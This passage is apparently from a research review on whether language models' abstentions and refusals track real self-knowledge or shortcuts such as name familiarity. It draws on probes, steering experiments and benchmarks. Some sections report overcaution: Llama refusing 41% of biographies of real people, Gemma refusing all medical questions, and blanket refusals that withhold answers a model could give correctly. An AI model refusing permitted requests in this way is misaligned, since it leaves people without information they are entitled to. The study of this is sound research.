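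Testing a single wording also isn't enough to show whether a model knows a fact. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-chat correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when asked what his professional field was, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information". A researcher who had used only the question would have concluded that the model didn't know the fact and was right to abstain.

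Researchers also have to decide how to treat entities that a model only partly knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded everything in between. This suited their purpose because it gave them two clearly different groups. In the within-band test, though, discarding those entities would probably make a model look better than it is, because they are likely to be the hardest to judge.

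The bands themselves have to be narrow, or popularity will still vary within them. An alternative is to fit a regression:

$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{abstain}_i) = \alpha + \beta u_i + \gamma \log v_i$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model doesn't know the answer to question *i* and 0 if it does, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the entity's pageviews. If *β* is positive, the model abstains more on unknown questions than on known ones about equally popular entities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a similar design with question difficulty instead of popularity. It gave models 1,000 questions without an option to abstain, repeated them with that option, and modelled abstention as a function of confidence and difficulty.

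The rarest band will usually contain few known questions. At the 5% accuracy that Cheang and colleagues found in their lowest bin, 1,000 questions would yield about 50 known ones, and an abstention rate measured on 50 questions has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Each band should also contain only one type of subject, since Gemma, for example, refused far more often on questions about people than on questions about cities.

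Some questions are also easier than others for every model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A model could therefore have a positive within-band difference because it recognises questions that are hard for models in general. Ashuach and colleagues address this by separately analysing the questions that only one of the two models gets right.

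Even then, a positive difference doesn't rule out the familiarity shortcut. Two chemists may have equal pageviews while the training data contains ten times as much text about one. The model has probably learned more facts about her, and her name is probably more familiar to it, so either could be the reason if it abstains less often on questions about her.

Researchers can better separate familiarity from self-knowledge by asking for two facts about the same person, one that the model can state correctly and one that it can't. The name is equally familiar in both questions, so a model that relies on familiarity alone should abstain equally often on both. The type of fact could still matter, since a model may have learned to avoid giving exact dates for anyone. Researchers could check this by comparing the same type of fact across people with equally familiar names.

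### Applying the test to long answers

A model's knowledge of a biography's subject is a matter of degree. Even on the best-documented subjects in Giordano and Razniewski's test, GPT-5.4 stated less than half of the available facts, so labelling a whole subject "known" or "unknown" would lose most of the information about what the model knows.

The test therefore has to work with individual facts. Researchers would choose a fixed set of points about each person, such as birthplace, profession and main employer. They would ask the model about each point separately, many times and in several wordings, and record how often it was right. They would then have it write biographies and record whether each biography made a claim, right or wrong, about each point. The within-band difference becomes the share of unknown points the model omits minus the share of known points it omits.

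For example, suppose a model knows the birthplaces of 30 out of 100 equally obscure painters. Its biographies give a birthplace for 24 of those 30 and for 35 of the other 70. It has omitted 20% of the known birthplaces and 50% of the unknown ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. The comparison uses only birthplaces because models leave out many minor facts for brevity, and they also tend not to have learned those facts.

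Researchers can plot how often a model omits a point against its chance of getting that point right, which avoids dividing points strictly into known and unknown. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring rule, the model should stop omitting points once that chance passes 60%. Ideally, researchers would estimate these chances from long answers, where models tend to be less accurate than on single questions.

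Refusals should be analyzed separately because they omit every point at once. A refusal loses very little if the model knows only 1 of 20 points about a person, but it loses most of a useful biography if the model knows 12. If refusals reflect self-knowledge, they should become less common within a rarity band as the number of known points rises.

### Hard cases

For most entities, the three explanations predict the same behaviour, because an obscure person's name is often both unfamiliar and associated with few facts. The table gives five cases in which their predictions can differ.

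| Case | Name-form shortcut | Familiarity shortcut | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous person and an obscure detail: the name of Marie Curie's dentist | Answers | Answers | Abstains |
| An obscure chemist whom the model knows well | Depends on the spelling | Answers if the name is familiar | Answers |
| An invented but ordinary name: the basketball player "Wilson Brown" | Answers | Abstains, unless the common first name and surname make it seem familiar | Abstains |
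| A rare person with a celebrity's name: a plumber called Michael Jordan | Answers | Answers, perhaps with facts about the basketball player | Abstains |
| An odd-looking famous name: Giannis Antetokounmpo, the basketball player | Abstains | Answers | Answers |

The questions about Marie Curie's dentist and the plumber best separate familiarity from self-knowledge, because the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact. A training experiment by Cheang and colleagues resembles the dentist question. They trained LLaMA to refuse on errors in which the subject's name had little influence. It then refused 82% of new errors of this kind, but only 28% of errors in which the name had a strong influence. Those errors mostly concern popular subjects, and the model refused them about as often as questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%), so its refusals did not separate the two.

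The obscure chemist mainly tests whether the model responds to popularity. If the training data contains a lot about her, her name is probably familiar too, so the familiarity shortcut and self-knowledge both predict that the model will answer. *It's All Training* (2026) makes this comparison on a large scale. One model abstained on 20% of entities central to its training data and 67% of others with similar pageviews.

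Invented names are common in abstention tests. *HalluLens* (2025) creates non-existent animals, plants and medicines by mixing parts of real names. When a model's training data is public, researchers can check that the names are new. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that its invented names typically occurred between 0 and 2 times in the training data, depending on the type of fact, while real names occurred between 112 and 1,989 times.

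A model's abstention on an invented name can at best rule out the name-form shortcut, and only if the name looks ordinary. In Ferrando and colleagues' research, Gemma 2 refused to answer a question about "Wilson Brown". The name's spelling doesn't easily explain that refusal, but this is only one example. Their misspelled "Michael Joordan" would be a poor test because it is both odd-looking and unfamiliar.

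Antetokounmpo also tests the name-form shortcut, because the name is unusual but the person is famous. A name that is rare in English may be ordinary in Greek or Polish, so researchers should measure oddness against the model's own training text where they can.

### When a shortcut is good enough

Using popularity alone to decide when to abstain can work well if the model knows almost nothing about rare entities. In the lowest of Cheang and colleagues' popularity bins, refusing every question would prevent 95 errors for every 5 correct answers lost. But in the highest bin, a model using this shortcut would answer every question and get 48% wrong.

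The value of a shortcut therefore depends on what people ask about. The table shows how Models A and B score on different mixtures of 1,000 questions. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one −3 and a refusal 0, as in Kang and colleagues' training.

| Questions about popular entities | A: right | A: wrong | A: score | B: right | B: wrong | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 950 | 616 | 46 | 1,094 |
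| 50% | 400 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 184 | 154 | −94 |

Model B does better when most questions concern popular entities, because it withholds some wrong answers that Model A gives. If most concern rare entities, Model A does better, even though it can't distinguish the questions it would answer correctly from the rest. Model B still gives wrong answers to a fifth of the many questions it can't answer correctly, and those errors outweigh its additional correct answers. A model that abstains based on imperfect estimates of its own accuracy can thus do worse than one with a blanket refusal, at least when errors are heavily penalized.

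But the blanket refusal is useless to anyone who needs information about a rare entity. In the last row, Model A refuses 190 questions it could have answered correctly. A historian who checks every claim might well prefer Model B, which gives 184 correct answers, even though it also gives 154 wrong ones.

A model that relies on the name-form shortcut would also withhold information about people whose names are unusual in the training data, even if they are famous. It would keep refusing after developers had taught it more about those people.

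All these scores concern single questions. In a biography, a cue that depends only on the name can make a model refuse or write less, but it can't indicate whether to leave out the birthplace or the profession. To correctly choose which claims about an obscure chemist to leave out, a model needs some signal of which facts about her it has learned.

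## Comparisons that hold popularity fixed

To compare a model's behaviour on equally popular entities, researchers need to know which ones it has read about. In *It's All Training*, the researchers knew this because they trained several models only on SYNTH, a corpus they had built by using other language models to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into questions, reasoning and answers. The largest model, Baguettotron-MoE, has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion at a time.

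They then asked it "What do you know about [entity]?" for 500 subjects of the source articles and 600 subjects of other Wikipedia articles. They chose the 600 to match the 500 on entity type and daily pageviews (the medians were 213 and 186). For comparison, they asked the same questions of OLMoE, an open model that also uses about 1 billion parameters at a time but was trained on ordinary web text.

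| Entities | Number | Baguettotron abstained | Baguettotron precision | OLMoE abstained | OLMoE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the source articles | 500 | 19.8% | 81.8% | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| Not in the source articles | 600 | 66.8% | 61.7% | 7.2% | 81.1% |
| Title never in SYNTH (part of the 600) | 302 | 74.2% | 55.2% | 11.9% | 77.5% |

Baguettotron abstained more than three times as often on the subjects outside its source articles as on those in them, although the two groups were about equally popular. Popularity alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

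OLMoE's precision was nearly the same on both groups, probably because the web contains plenty of text about each. This helps rule out the explanation that the second group was harder to write about. OLMoE's low abstention rates are less informative because it hardly ever abstains on anything.

Baguettotron's training data mentioned some of the 600 subjects, because Wikipedia articles mention one another's subjects. The researchers searched all 78 million training examples and found 298 of the 600 titles. Some matches were accidental, such as the 87,597 for the title "The 1". Baguettotron abstained on 59% of the subjects whose titles appeared and 74% of those whose titles didn't.

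### What the model could have learned from

The usual argument for a shortcut depends on most "I don't know" labels falling on rare entities, which wasn't true of SYNTH. About 20% of its examples end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge, but the researchers assigned these outcomes at random across the source articles, to questions designed to be absurd, ambiguous or unanswerable. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn that unpopular subjects call for a refusal. It probably learned to refuse questions that have no good answer, then did the same for names it had rarely seen in training. Some of the absurd questions may have contained made-up names, which would have taught it more directly to refuse unfamiliar ones.

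The table's precision figures cover only answers in which the model attempted a description, and they leave out claims that the Wikipedia article neither supports nor contradicts. Excluding those claims makes both models look better than they would under FActScore. In its 199 attempts on subjects outside the source articles, Baguettotron made 3,500 claims. The subjects' Wikipedia articles supported 27% of them, contradicted 17% and didn't settle the rest. OLMoE made far more claims in its 557 attempts, and the Wikipedia articles supported 43% of them. Baguettotron should therefore have abstained even more often than it did.

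Leaving out the abstentions matters here because the software that splits answers into claims also splits refusals, and treats sentences about the model's lack of knowledge as facts. Including refusals would have raised Baguettotron's precision on the 600 subjects from 62% to 77%.

The result is good evidence that abstention can vary with exposure when popularity is nearly constant. It doesn't show whether the model responded to unfamiliar names or to missing facts, because the two occurred together in SYNTH. The researchers generated about 100 examples from every passage they used, so a subject with its own article had both a familiar name and many repeated facts, while most of the other subjects had neither.

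The subjects whose titles appeared only in passing don't separate the effect of a familiar name from that of known facts either. Baguettotron abstained less often on them, possibly because the names were familiar. But when it attempted an answer, its precision on these subjects must have been above 62%, since it was 55% on the others and 62% overall. The model may have learned some facts along with the names.

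SYNTH would allow a better test. It uses only the opening summary for about 40,000 of its less central articles, so researchers could ask the model about one fact from the summary and another from later in the same article while keeping the name equally familiar.

The source articles came mostly from Wikipedia's list of "vital" topics, while the others came from articles that editors had rated as good but left off that list. The two groups may therefore still differ in ways that pageviews and entity type don't capture. Training a second model on the 600 and withholding the 500 would show whether exposure causes the difference in abstention rates, because the rates should swap if it does.

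Baguettotron also included somewhat fewer facts in its answers when it was uncertain. Before answering, it writes a short reasoning trace with symbols that mark steps as certain or uncertain. When the uncertain marks outnumbered the certain ones, its FActScore was 0.41 instead of 0.50, and its answers contained roughly 15–20% fewer facts. At those rates, if a confident answer contained 100 facts, about 50 of them unsupported, an uncertain answer would contain 80 to 85, with 47 to 50 unsupported. The reduction was just large enough to keep the number of unsupported facts from rising. GPT-5 did not achieve this on obscure rivers, although the comparison doesn't hold popularity fixed.

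### Asking models which name they know better

A pairwise test is another way to separate fame from knowledge. Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two entities they knew more about. The test used 3,350 pairs drawn from 400 real entities in NameRank and 30 invented ones, and the models could also answer "equal" or "neither".

To turn these choices into a ranking, Li and Shi used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in ranking chess players and chatbots. It gives every entity *i* a positive score *s<sub>i</sub>*, chosen so that

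$$P(i \text{ is chosen over } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

fits the choices as closely as possible. Their version also allows for ties.

Each model's ranking correlated at 0.53 to 0.61 with the number of NameRank's 36 models that recognised the entity. Among entities that a model knew, its ranking correlated at −0.09 to 0.04 with the scores of its own earlier answers. The three rankings correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.91. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect general fame rather than each model's own knowledge.

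The two main figures cover different ranges of entities, which could explain part of the difference between them but not all of it. The first includes entities that almost no model recognised, while the second includes only those the model knew, and correlations tend to shrink when the items in a sample are similar. But fame predicted the models' choices even among known entities. When two known entities differed in recognition rate by at least 15 points, the models chose the more widely recognised one 81–82% of the time.

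The scores of the models' earlier answers are a bigger problem. Each score comes from a single answer, graded partly by how much of a reference text it covered. An answer will cover less of a reference packed with specific facts than of a vague one, even if the model knows both entities equally well. The models' choices agreed with the order of these scores in only 34–40% of cases, compared with about 50% for random choices. A model's inability to judge its own knowledge wouldn't push agreement below chance, so the scores probably measure something other than how much the model knows. Li and Shi say their raw scores aren't suitable for comparing depth of knowledge across entities. The correlation of about zero is therefore weak evidence that models can't judge their own knowledge.

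A smaller part of the experiment is more useful because it covers pairs in which the model had shown knowledge of the less famous entity but not of the more famous one.

| Model | Pairs | Chose the entity it knew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 36% |

The models chose the famous entity in at most 9% of these pairs. They answered "neither" in 35–64% of them, compared with 10–20% when fame and knowledge agreed. Fame apparently affected how willing the models were to claim knowledge, but rarely led them to claim knowledge they lacked.

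These samples are small, and the definition of an unknown entity makes the result look somewhat too good. Li and Shi counted an entity as unknown if the model had earlier refused to describe it or had given a very poor answer. A model that habitually refuses on a certain name would also avoid choosing it here, even if it could recall facts about it. The two entities in each pair also aren't equally popular, since the more famous one had to lead by at least 5 points in recognition.

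The close agreement between the three rankings also does not show that they failed to reflect each model's own knowledge. Large models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and Ashuach and colleagues found that similar-sized models tend to get the same questions right, so three rankings that perfectly reflected each model's knowledge would still agree much of the time.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could separate popularity from exposure more directly because they used OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They counted how often 2,000 entities (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) appeared in OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens, then asked the models which of two entities was more popular.

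The most informative results are for the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. The table gives correlations with the number of mentions in the training data.

| Entities | Wikipedia pageviews | OLMo 7B's ranking | OLMo 32B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five types | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Products | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

OLMo's rankings track mentions better than pageviews do, so they must contain some information about the training text that pageviews don't. For people, though, the correlations are low and could be close to zero. Even the higher correlations may partly reflect spelling, because a name made of common words could both appear often and look well known.

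Mozafari and colleagues asked models about popularity rather than testing their knowledge, and the task gave no reason to abstain. The result makes it more plausible that a model has a rough estimate of how often a rare name appeared in its training data, but a model could have that estimate and still write a confident biography.

### Abstaining when answers disagree

A procedure outside the model can also decide when to abstain. ConGrs, introduced in *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025), generates five answers to the same prompt and aligns them word by word. It keeps only the text that appears in enough of the answers. A second model then joins that text into a readable paragraph, or abstains if too little remains. ConGrs does not use pageviews or how unusual a name is.

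They tested it on biographies of 100 people from FActScore. The table shows the average for the five original answers and the results at two thresholds. A threshold of 0.3 keeps text found in at least two of the five answers, and 0.5 keeps text found in at least three.

| Model | Method | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | People answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Original answers | 68% | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% |
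| | ConGrs, 0.3 | 72% | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| | ConGrs, 0.5 | 80% | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Original answers | 64% | 16.4 | 6.5 | 59% |
| | ConGrs, 0.3 | 83% | 22.2 | 2.7 | 46% |
| | ConGrs, 0.5 | 85% | 18.4 | 1.8 | 43% |
| OLMo-2-32B | Original answers | 74% | 26.0 | 7.8 | 98% |
| | ConGrs, 0.3 | 82% | 26.8 | 4.6 | 92% |
| | ConGrs, 0.5 | 86% | 18.7 | 2.8 | 83% |

All three models were asked about the same people, so the rows for the original answers compare them with popularity held fixed. Llama refused 41% of the requests, while Qwen and OLMo refused 2–3%, and popularity can't explain that difference. Llama was no more precise than the others about the people it did describe, possibly because it had learned less or refused the wrong requests.

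With the higher threshold, ConGrs removed about two thirds of Qwen's unsupported facts per answer and only 9% of its supported ones. Part of this improvement came from dropping whole biographies. In Qwen's original answers, the people on whom ConGrs abstained had an average FActScore of 0.31 at the lower threshold and 0.20 at the higher one, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for everyone. ConGrs therefore dropped people about whom Qwen was usually wrong, although the averages for those people cover only about 8 and 15 people.

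These results don't show that disagreement works equally well at every level of popularity. The people ConGrs dropped may mostly have been obscure, in which case a rule based on pageviews might have dropped many of the same ones. Ghosh and colleagues divided the people into five groups by pageviews, but they compared precision and numbers of facts, which isn't enough for the within-band test. They did find that disagreement means different things for popular and rare people. Five answers about a celebrity may differ because each includes different true details, so even a very low threshold let through few extra errors. For rare people, variation was more often a sign of invented details, and a high threshold worked better.

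Their example of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko holds both popularity and the name constant. All five of Qwen's answers correctly described him as a former Russian footballer who moved to Tottenham Hotspur, but they gave five different dates of birth, all wrong. ConGrs would keep the profession and club and drop the date. A familiarity shortcut can't produce this kind of claim withholding. ConGrs can still err, since most of the answers also agreed on the false claim that he had come up through Spartak Moscow's youth academy.

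Qwen itself stated an exact birth date every time. The differences between its answers contained information about which facts it had learned, but it didn't use that information when writing any single answer.

### Invented names and invented facts

Tests with invented entities hold popularity and exposure fixed at zero. Any difference in abstention between two invented names must therefore come from something else, such as their spelling, the type of entity or the wording of the question.

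*PhantomBench* contains over 60,000 invented terms and entities, made by recombining parts of real ones and kept only if they had no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Across six small and medium-sized models, 16% of responses failed to abstain when the models were asked whether the thing existed, and 33% when they were asked what the name meant. The second question implies that there is something to explain. It may also be partly answerable, since anyone with medical training could guess what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean if it existed.

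Rates of failing to abstain varied much more between models than between questions. Gemma 3-12B failed to abstain 73% of the time and Llama 3.1-8B only 7%. But because abstention on invented concepts is correlated with abstention on real ones, part of Llama's low rate may reflect a general readiness to abstain. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) similarly reports that the fine-tuned model that refused most often in its main factuality tests was also the best at catching unanswerable questions in UnknownBench, which includes questions about invented concepts. UnknownBench has an equal number of answerable questions, so it can also be used to measure unwarranted refusals.

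In *HalluLens*, Google's Gemma models never accepted an invented medicine as real, but only because they refused to give medical advice of any kind. They would presumably have refused questions about real medicines too, so their perfect score isn't evidence that they can distinguish invented medicines from real ones.

Llama-3.3-70B's results show how much the type of subject can matter. The model accepted 67% of the invented entities in HalluLens, which include animals, plants and bacteria, but refused to write about 41% of the real people in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. The prompts were different, but if the model responded mainly to familiarity, it should have refused more often on the invented entities. Its refusals, like Gemma's on Polish names, look more like caution about biographies. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, it refused only 19% of requests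 for a paragraph about entities from PopQA, a question set that covers many things besides people.

Invented facts about famous people test the familiarity shortcut more directly. Ghosh and colleagues gave the same models, along with smaller versions, 250 prompts about meetings between historical figures that never took place. The names were familiar, so a model relying on familiarity alone should have described the meetings. Five of the six models did so less than 6% of the time, two almost never. OLMo-2-32B answered about 25% of the prompts, and ConGrs with the higher threshold reduced this to 6%.

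These models can decline a question about a familiar name, but they may not have needed to know the limits of their own knowledge to do it. If two people lived centuries apart, a model that knows their dates can work out that they never met. A model that doesn't know an obscure chemist's birthplace can't reject the question by similar reasoning, because she was certainly born somewhere.

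## What internal signals of familiarity track

A model can omit an obscure chemist's birthplace for lack of knowledge only if its internal state differs between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. Researchers look for such differences in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property it predicts, although the model may not use that information. For a probe that distinguishes real names from invented ones, AUROC is the chance that it scores a random real name above a random invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

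A probe that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones could be detecting spelling, popularity, exposure or the number of facts the model can state. These are usually correlated, so a high AUROC doesn't show which one it detects.

### Can spelling explain the signal?

Brzezinka trained probes to tell his real Polish entities from the invented ones. The probes used activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. He tested them on names left out of training. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family. The last column shows how closely a similar probe's scores followed pageviews among the real entities.

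| Model | AUROC, real vs invented | Correlation with pageviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.57 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.11 |

The best classifier trained only on the letters of each name reached 0.786, so the probes must have used something that this classifier couldn't find. Spelling could still be part of it, because the letters-only classifier learned only from the names in the dataset, whereas a language model is trained on far more Polish text and can probably better detect whether a surname sounds natural. Brzezinka didn't control for how common the parts of each name were, and he accepts that a spelling shortcut may explain some of the result.

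The wording of the question mattered little. The probes kept 96–101% of their AUROC when an English question with the same name replaced the Polish one. For names the probes hadn't seen in training, this held for the Bielik models, but the two Gemma models kept only 74–93%.

Spelling is a less likely explanation for the signals that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active mainly on entities whose attributes the model could recall, or mainly on those whose attributes it got wrong. The features that best separated the two groups did so for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and appeared in the middle layers of the model.

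One feature was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The made-up titles use ordinary words, so the second feature can't depend on odd spelling alone. The researchers also tested 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-entity features were active on these titles more often than known-entity features, which suggests that they don't only detect invented names.

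Another way to rule out spelling is to keep the name the same and change what the model has read. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to predict what share of questions about an entity a model would answer correctly. KEEN uses only the model's activations on the entity's name in the phrase "This document describes [name]". They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 16 percentage points and KEEN's estimate rose by 18.

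The subject's spelling and popularity hadn't changed, so they can't explain the increase. But the extra text made the name more familiar and also taught the model facts, so this experiment can't separate familiarity from knowledge.

### Popularity or exposure

Brzezinka's probes tracked popularity well only in models trained heavily on Polish. The correlation with pageviews ranged from 0.35 to 0.57 across four Bielik models and from 0.28 to 0.36 across three PLLuM models, but never exceeded 0.11 in Gemma-4 or Qwen3. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Bielik (1.5 billion parameters) had a much higher correlation than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

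Two PLLuM models allow a more direct comparison because they are existing models trained further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in its PLLuM version. Each comparison used the same entities and pageviews, so the rise must come from the later training, most likely from the Polish text.

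This suggests that the signal reflects how often an entity appeared in the model's training data, and follows popularity only when more popular entities appeared more often. If the training data includes a lot of Polish text, a famous Polish novelist will appear in it far more often than an obscure one. If it includes little, both may appear only a few times, which could be enough for the model to distinguish them from an invented name but not from each other.

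Brzezinka's training method could have biased this probe towards tracking popularity, because its examples of real entities came from the three most-viewed deciles. But the same method produced probes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 that hardly tracked popularity. A bigger limitation is that the twelve models come from four families, so they amount to only about four independent cases.

Gottesman and Geva compared how well KEEN and pageviews predict accuracy on short questions. Across six models, KEEN's estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, and pageviews at 0.25 to 0.32. The lower figures understate how well pageviews predict accuracy, because a few celebrities have so many views that they dominate the calculation.

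Taking the logarithm of pageviews reduces that problem. For biographies by Vicuna 13B, it raised the correlation between popularity and FActScore from 0.37 to 0.65, about as high as the 0.66 for KEEN, which uses the model's own activations. Gottesman and Geva report that KEEN did better with every other model and task.

### From familiarity to correct answers

Familiarity seems to reflect more than popularity. Brzezinka ran a regression that controlled for pageviews and entity type, and familiarity still helped predict which entities Bielik-11B (*p* = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (*p* < 0.001) got wrong.

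These *p*-values measure how surprising the result would be if familiarity added nothing, so they don't show how much it added. The Qwen result also depends on very few successes, since Qwen was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities. Neither model refused any question in his test, even though their activations contained some information about their likely errors.

In Bielik and PLLuM, the probes were better at detecting invented names than at detecting errors. Bielik's AUROC fell from 0.934 for real versus invented entities to 0.764 for right versus wrong answers about real ones, and PLLuM's fell from 0.903 to 0.722. Qwen's rose from 0.859 to 0.914, but the second figure depends on those same 7 successes. Some decline in the other two models is unsurprising because Brzezinka had trained the probes only to separate real from invented entities. It is also plausible that a model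 could have seen a minor footballer's name in training without learning which clubs he played for. Measuring how much five sampled answers differed in meaning detected errors slightly better than the probes did, with AUROCs of 0.805 for Bielik and 0.782 for PLLuM, though the differences could be due to chance.

KEEN is trained to predict accuracy directly. A version that Gottesman and Geva trained only on short-question accuracy also predicted the FActScore of biographies, with a correlation of about 0.6. By contrast, training models to abstain on short questions has mostly failed to make their biographies more careful. Estimating how much a model knows about someone may therefore be easier than teaching it to use that estimate in a long answer.

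However, a model may contain facts that it can't state. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 on one subject, it got worse at answering questions about others. They picked out 85 subjects on which accuracy had fallen without a matching fall in KEEN's estimate. On these subjects, average accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while KEEN's estimate went from 0.46 to 0.49.

They then took the fine-tuned model's activations for each subject's name from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the network, skipping most of the later layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still encoded the facts, but its later layers had stopped it from outputting them. If abstention had depended on a signal like KEEN's, the model would have kept answering questions that it now got wrong. KEEN also tended to overestimate accuracy on the subjects that models answered least accurately,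 where abstaining would matter most.

### What happens when researchers change the signal

Probes find correlations, so researchers must change the activations to learn whether the signal can affect refusals. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about unknown entities. When they amplified the "unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer produce that feature, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

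They had found the feature in the base model, the version that precedes chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning teaches a model what to write when it encounters something unfamiliar. The feature also affected recall. Amplifying it reduced the model's attention to the entity's name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts about the entity.

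Brzezinka ran a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B with 42 athletes in each group. He subtracted the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from those for well-known ones to get a "familiarity direction". He then added or subtracted this direction at one layer while the model wrote its answer.

| Athletes | Refused normally | Refused when made to seem familiar | Refused when made to seem unfamiliar |
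|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

Changing Gemma's internal signals to mark obscure and invented athletes as familiar led it to write fluent but made-up biographies of them. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the text to nonsense, so general disruption of the model doesn't explain the effect.

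The experiment covers only one model and one kind of entity. Brzezinka also calculated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, which may make the effect look larger than it is. The direction could also reflect popularity or spelling, because it contrasts famous athletes with a mixture of obscure and invented ones. Because he applied the change throughout the answer, the result shows that the direction can control Gemma's refusals but not that it normally does.

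Gemma's ordinary refusals suggest that familiarity explains only part of its behavior. A familiarity probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.91, which well-known athletes Gemma would refuse to describe. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6, which could be chance, so something else seems to determine which unfamiliar names Gemma refuses. Activations in later layers predicted those refusals with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, but the answer may already be determined by that point.

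A briefer change to the activations can have a much smaller effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards refusing just before it wrote its first word. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, nearly all the new responses began like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Pushing the model away from refusing turned most of its refusals into wrong answers, so refusing hadn't kept it from stating many facts correctly.

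### A familiar name and a missing fact

A model that relies on familiarity should make mistakes when it recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. According to VentureBeat's account, the model has a "default" circuit that makes it decline questions, and recognising an entity suppresses that circuit. The model can then give a false answer if it lacks the specific information.

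ht0324, in a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of a name that may be familiar enough to suppress a refusal. This is the familiarity shortcut at work inside a released model.

KEEN can't identify a specific missing fact either. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon without indicating whether the model knows which military academy he attended. A model could use such an estimate to decide whether to write about Napoleon, or how much, but not which claims to leave out. The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* comes closer to what a biography requires because it assesses each claim separately.

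Activations at the end of a question could contain more specific information, since by then the model has processed the requested attribute as well as the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such information in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, using only questions it had tried to answer. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

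The score is moderate, and the right and wrong answers came from different entities as well as different questions, so the feature might still reflect the model's overall familiarity with the entity. Comparing a known and an unknown fact about the same person would show whether it does.

Kazei tested whether activations contain more information about the model's upcoming answer than the question's text does. He compared his probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words and length. He found two separate signals in Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the probes were than the best text classifier.

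| Prediction | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Llama would refuse | 18.4 | 25.4 |
| Whether an attempted answer would be right | 20.8 | 17.7 |

The second row excludes refusals, so the probe wasn't just detecting that Llama was about to refuse. Llama's activations partly predicted which of its attempted answers would be wrong, so its refusals didn't reflect all the information available to it.

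A word-based classifier learns little from a name that appears in only one question, so the probes' advantage over it could come partly from information about names rather than individual facts. But when Kazei trained a probe to predict correctness on one dataset and tested it on another, the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome.

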